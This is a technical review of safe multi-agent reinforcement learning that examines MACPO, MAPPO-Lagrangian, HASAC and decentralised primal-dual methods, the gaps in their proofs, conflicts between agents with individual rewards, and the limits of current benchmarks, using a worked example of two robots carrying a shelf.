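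Centralisation gives the agents better information. A common reward means that all agents rank joint policies the same way, and the proofs for MACPO and similar algorithms depend on this shared ranking.

### Splitting a team's gain

Suppose two robots carry a shelf, and each can pull left or right. They share this reward:

| | B pulls left | B pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| A pulls left | 8 | 4 |
| A pulls right | 0 | 20 |

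If both robots choose at random, they earn 8 on average. If both pull right, they earn 20, a gain of 12. We can divide this gain between them by switching one robot at a time from choosing at random to pulling right. If A switches first, the average rises from 8 to 10, so A's share is 2. When B then switches, it rises to 20, so B's share is 10. In the opposite order, B's share is 4 and A's is 8. Each robot's share depends on the order, but the total is always 12.

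This is the advantage decomposition, which *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* takes from earlier work by Kuba and colleagues. For any order of the agents,

Δ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = Δ₁(s, a₁) + Δ₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Δₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ)

where Δ is the joint advantage. Δₘ is the extra value of agent m's action, given the actions of the agents before it and averaged over those of the agents after it. The intermediate values cancel, so the identity holds for any team reward.

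The decomposition suggests that agents should update one at a time. Suppose A currently pulls left and B pulls right, for a reward of 4. A could raise the reward to 20 by switching alone, and B could raise it to 8. If both switch at once, the reward falls to 0. If they take turns, the second robot sees what the first has done and has no reason to switch. The team earns 20 if A goes first but only 8 if B does, and in both cases neither robot can improve the result alone. Taking turns prevents updates from lowering the reward, but it doesn't ensure the best outcome.

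### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

MACPO adds safety constraints to this scheme. The agents share a reward, but each has its own costs and budgets. In the idealised version, the agents update in random order, and agent m chooses its new policy π̄ₘ to maximise

E[Δₘ(s, a₁, …, aₘ)] − ν KL_max(πₘ, π̄ₘ).

The states come from the old joint policy, and the earlier agents' actions come from their new policies. KL_max is the largest divergence between agent m's old and new policies in any state, and ν is a constant. The agent must also keep an estimate of its costs within budget and, to protect the other agents' budgets, limit how far its policy moves.

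The main theorem states that if the agents start with a safe joint policy, their return never falls and every agent stays within budget at every update. The proof of improvement starts from a bound on the new return:

J(π̄) ≥ J(π) + Σₘ {E[Δₘ(s, a₁, …, aₘ)] − ν KL_max(πₘ, π̄ₘ)}.

Each agent maximises one term of this sum, and it could make that term zero by keeping its old policy. So no term is negative, and the return can't fall. This step requires a common reward because every term has to measure the same return.

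The safety proof doesn't involve the reward. It uses a bound on each agent's cost:

Cᵢ(π̄) ≤ Cᵢ(π) + E[Δᵢᶜ(s, aᵢ)] + νᵢ Σₘ KL_max(πₘ, π̄ₘ)

where Δᵢᶜ is the cost advantage of agent i's own action, averaged over the others' old policies, and νᵢ is proportional to its largest absolute value. As printed, this bound is wrong if other agents can affect agent i's cost through the state. Suppose robot A decides at each step whether B's battery will be flat at the next, and nothing B does makes any difference. B's cost advantage is then zero for every action, so νᵢ is zero too, and the bound implies that B's cost can't rise. But if A starts blocking the charger on 20 per cent of steps instead of 10, B's expected discounted cost doubles from 0.9 to 1.8 at γ = 0.9.

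The team-cost bound of Aydeniz and colleagues has a similar gap. MACPO's bound holds if no agent can affect another's costs. Otherwise, one repair would be to apply the advantage decomposition to costs as well, so that each agent accounts for how its own change affects everyone's costs.

Even where the theory holds, it permits only tiny steps. If γ = 0.99, the largest cost advantage is 1 and another agent has one unit of its budget left, an agent that picks each of two actions half the time may raise one of them to only about 50.4 per cent. As any agent's cost approaches its budget, the distance that the others may move shrinks towards zero. The practical algorithm is bolder:

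1. Run the current joint policy. Estimate the team's advantage with one central critic and each agent's cost advantages with its own cost critics.
2. Pick an agent at random from those still to update. Approximate its objective and costs as linear and the divergence, now averaged over states, as quadratic. Solve for the best small step within the cost limits.
3. Shorten the step until the sampled data show an improvement and acceptable costs. If no such step exists, take one that only lowers cost.
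4. Reweight the data to account for the agent's new policy, and move on to the next agent.

In the shelf example, suppose both robots start by acting at random and A's update raises its chance of pulling right from 50 to 80 per cent. The algorithm multiplies the weight of past samples by 1.6 if A pulled right and by 0.4 if it did not. B's estimated value for pulling right then rises from 12 to 16.8, while its value for pulling left falls from 4 to 1.6.

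MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces the second and third steps with a multiplier for each cost and limits policy changes by clipping, as proximal policy optimisation does. This is simpler to compute, but in the printed pseudocode every multiplier restarts from zero in each round of training, so the agent has to find the right value again within a few gradient steps (five in the experiments).

The abstract of *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* claims guarantees for both of its methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, but the theorem covers only the idealised algorithm, and the experiments start from unsafe policies. Over five training runs per task, both methods brought costs to about zero, while IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, which have no constraints, often exceeded the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and it also beat unconstrained MAPPO on the harder tasks with a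 four-legged robot. Neither method earned more reward than HAPPO on any task. MACPO did less well in the later tests of WCMASAC.

### HASAC

HASAC, the multi-agent soft actor-critic of Liu and colleagues, also has agents update in turn but has no safety constraints. All agents share a reward and a bonus for one another's entropy. In each state, agent m's ideal new policy is

π̄ₘ(aₘ | s) ∝ exp(Q̄ₘ(s, aₘ)/α)

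where Q̄ₘ averages the team's soft Q-function over the new policies of agents that have already updated and the old policies of the rest.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions and exact values, a full round of updates never lowers the soft return. The proof uses the same decomposition, and the common reward plays the same role as in MACPO. The soft return is bounded, so it converges. A limit where no agent would change its policy is a quantal response equilibrium.

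They also claim that one round of updates finds the best of all joint policies for the current Q-function. Their own calculations contradict this. Take the matrix game from the section on maximum-entropy policies, where matching on A, B or C earns 5, 10 or 20. If the agents' choices differ, they lose 20. The average rewards below follow from the final policies that the paper reports:

| Temperature | Most likely action | Its probability | Average reward |
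|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100% | 5.0 |
| 5 | A | 98% | 4.3 |
| 10 | C | 96% | 16.5 |
| 15 | C | 74% | 2.7 |
| 20 | C | 47% | −7.3 |

This game has only one state, so the Q-function never changes. At a temperature of 1, the agents settle on A, whereas the claim implies that they would reach C after a single round. The proof shows only that no agent can improve the outcome by changing alone, which leaves open the possibility that several agents could improve it by changing together. The weaker result, that the soft return never falls, still holds.

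The table also shows that entropy helps only within a narrow range of temperatures. At a temperature of 5, the agents stay at the worst of the three equilibria, and at 15 they mismatch so often that they earn less than they would by always choosing A. The limits are less sharp in practice, since the trained version of HASAC also reached C at 5.

By the paper's own count, HASAC performed best in 31 of 35 tasks across six benchmarks. It won at least 90 per cent of games on seven of eight StarCraft maps. On one hard map, where five units face six, its median win rate was 90 per cent, compared with 75 to 78 per cent for the best-known alternatives. On two other maps, MAPPO or HATRPO (another algorithm with sequential updates) did better. These results are strong for cooperative teams but provide no evidence about safety.

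### When the rewards differ

Suppose that the two robots carrying the shelf belong to different companies. The totals are the same as before, but each robot now learns from its own reward. Both start by pulling right and take turns to switch to whatever earns them more:

| | A's reward | B's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pull right | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| A switches to left | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B switches to left | 1 | 7 | 8 |

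Every update benefits the robot that makes it. Yet A's update cuts the total from 20 to 4, and after both updates each robot is worse off than at the start. They then stay there, because pulling left is A's better choice whatever B does. (If A pulls right while B pulls left, both earn nothing.)

The advantage decomposition still holds for each robot's return. A's own update raises its return by 1 and B's update lowers it by 3, so A's return falls by 2. MACPO's proof requires both contributions to be at least zero, but A controls only its own, and B chose its update to raise B's reward. HASAC's proof fails at the same step. In a Markov potential game, each update would still raise the potential, though perhaps not the total return.

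Safety guarantees depend less on a common reward. The cost bound in MACPO does not involve reward, so a repaired version would also apply to agents with individual rewards. Each agent would have to accept limits on its learning that protect the other agents' cost budgets, and disclose enough about its own costs for them to protect its budget.

### Private rewards and a common goal

Some methods do without a central controller but still have every agent work for the group. Each agent i has a private reward and its own constraint, and together they maximise the average return,

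(1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢ(π), subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every agent i.

This is still a team objective. To follow its gradient, an agent needs every agent's reward critic Qⱼ, cost critic Gⱼ and multiplier λⱼ, because it has to raise the average of Qⱼ − λⱼGⱼ across agents. The main technical problem is how agents can estimate this average by communicating only with their neighbours.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safe Dec-PG, in which agents exchange information over a peer-to-peer network and each agent's constraints may depend on every agent's actions. They describe it as the first decentralised policy-gradient method for such constraints with a known convergence rate. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* criticises the method's reliance on consensus, which in effect makes neighbouring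 agents share parameters and can lead to worse policies.

*Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) limits communication to agents within κ links of each other. It assumes that an agent's influence on others falls exponentially with distance, so the error from ignoring distant agents shrinks exponentially as κ grows. Objectives and constraints can be any suitably smooth function of how often an agent visits each state and action, not just sums of rewards and costs, which allows goals such as exploration or imitation.

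Finding the best joint policy is NP-hard in general, so Ying and colleagues look for a stationary point, where no small change in the policies or multipliers improves the Lagrangian to first order. Reaching one within a tolerance of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³·⁵ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the error from limited communication. Halving ε multiplies this sample bound by about 11.

*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the most recent of the three methods. Each agent's policy depends on the states and policy parameters of agents up to κₚ links away. To protect privacy, agents send their parameters and multipliers only to direct neighbours. Each agent keeps estimates of all other agents' parameters and multipliers, and refines them using information from its neighbours.

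This protects less than it might seem to, because one of the theorems proves that every agent's estimates converge to the true values, so each agent eventually learns the policy parameters and multipliers of all the others. Reward signals also have to travel κ + 2κₚ links, which is at least three. The test network is a 5-by-5 grid of radio transmitters in which diagonal neighbours are also linked, so the transmitter in the middle receives every agent's rewards even at the minimum of three links.

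In that test, each transmitter earns a reward for every packet it delivers without interference and has a limit on how often it may transmit. Dai and colleagues report better performance than existing algorithms. They prove that the policies become approximately stationary, but acknowledge that they have not proved that the policies satisfy the constraints, and that a stationary point need not be a Nash equilibrium.

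When agents have individual objectives, the larger problem is that they may be unwilling to do what is best for the group. In the shelf example, these methods would try to keep both robots pulling right, for a total reward of 20, but A would then get 3 when it could get 4 by pulling left. A could also misreport its rewards during training, and these methods rely on the rewards that agents report. If A reported 24 instead of 4 for pulling left while B pulls right, the total for that outcome would appear to be 24, so the outcome A prefers would also appear best for the group.

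### One owner or several

The cooperative approach works best when one organisation owns all the agents. A warehouse operator wants its shelves moved and doesn't care which robot earns the reward. Giving each robot its own objective would create an unnecessary conflict, and in the example it would reduce the total from 20 to 8. A single owner can also train all the robots in one simulator, with access to every observation and cost.

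The theory is also stronger when agents share a reward, since improvement proofs like those for MACPO and HASAC have no general counterpart for individual rewards. Some of the best experimental results on safety, including those for MADAC and Def-MARL, also come from agents with a common reward. Coordination can be necessary for safety even when each agent's decision looks safe on its own. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* gives the example of two cars that each decide to cross an unprotected junction, unaware of the other.

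Assuming a common reward leaves out much of the problem when agents have separate owners. Two car manufacturers can't be expected to share their critics, and neither has an obvious reason to delay its own passengers to save time for the other's. Ying and colleagues point out that collecting data centrally can be a problem when the system is large or the data are private. Even if the owners train together, one may later retrain its agent alone. In the shelf example, A's owner would gain 1 by doing so if B's policy stayed the same.

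The owners might still reach the cooperative outcome by contract. B earns 17 if both robots pull right and 7 at the equilibrium where both pull left, so B's owner could pay A's owner 2 per trip to keep A pulling right, and both owners would be better off than at the equilibrium. But someone would have to enforce the agreement, and the learning algorithms described here don't do that.

### What the benchmarks measure

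The most widely used benchmarks provide little evidence about agents with conflicting objectives. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, introduced alongside MACPO, divides the body of a simulated robot among several agents. One agent might control a leg, for example. The agents share a reward for moving the robot, and *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* describes the benchmark as fully cooperative.

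The benchmark's agents often share the same costs too. In the tasks with a four-legged robot, the cost is 1 if the robot's torso comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or the robot topples over. All the agents are attached to the same torso, so this cost can't separate one agent's safety from another's. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the harder part of MACPO's setting, where one agent can stay within its own cost budget while causing another to exceed its budget.

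Safety-Gymnasium has similar limitations. Ji and colleagues evaluate 16 algorithms in 54 environments, many of which are single-agent tasks. Several of the multi-agent robots are single bodies divided among agents. In the velocity tasks, the cost depends on the robot's speed, which is a property of the whole body. Other tasks use a pair of robotic hands to move a ball, and the hands' objectives are unlikely to conflict.

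These benchmarks are useful for comparing algorithms on difficult control problems with many joints. An algorithm could score well on all of them, however, and still fail when two cars meet at a merge. To test individual objectives, a benchmark needs games in which the agents' interests partly conflict, and its results should include:

- Each agent's return, as well as the total. A total of 20 in the shelf example conceals a split of 3 and 17.
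- Each agent's violations, during training and afterwards, and the share of episodes in which any agent breaks a limit. An average over agents can hide one that is always over budget.
- The gain from deviating. To estimate it, hold the other agents' policies fixed and retrain one agent to raise its own return within the constraints. The result is only a lower bound, because the retrained agent may miss its best policy. The report should also specify whether the agent had to respect only its own constraints or everyone's.
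- The spread across training runs with different random seeds. If five runs out of five end with safe policies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 45 per cent.

Tests should also include deliberate interference, since by October 2026 researchers had found trained safe policies to be vulnerable to attack.
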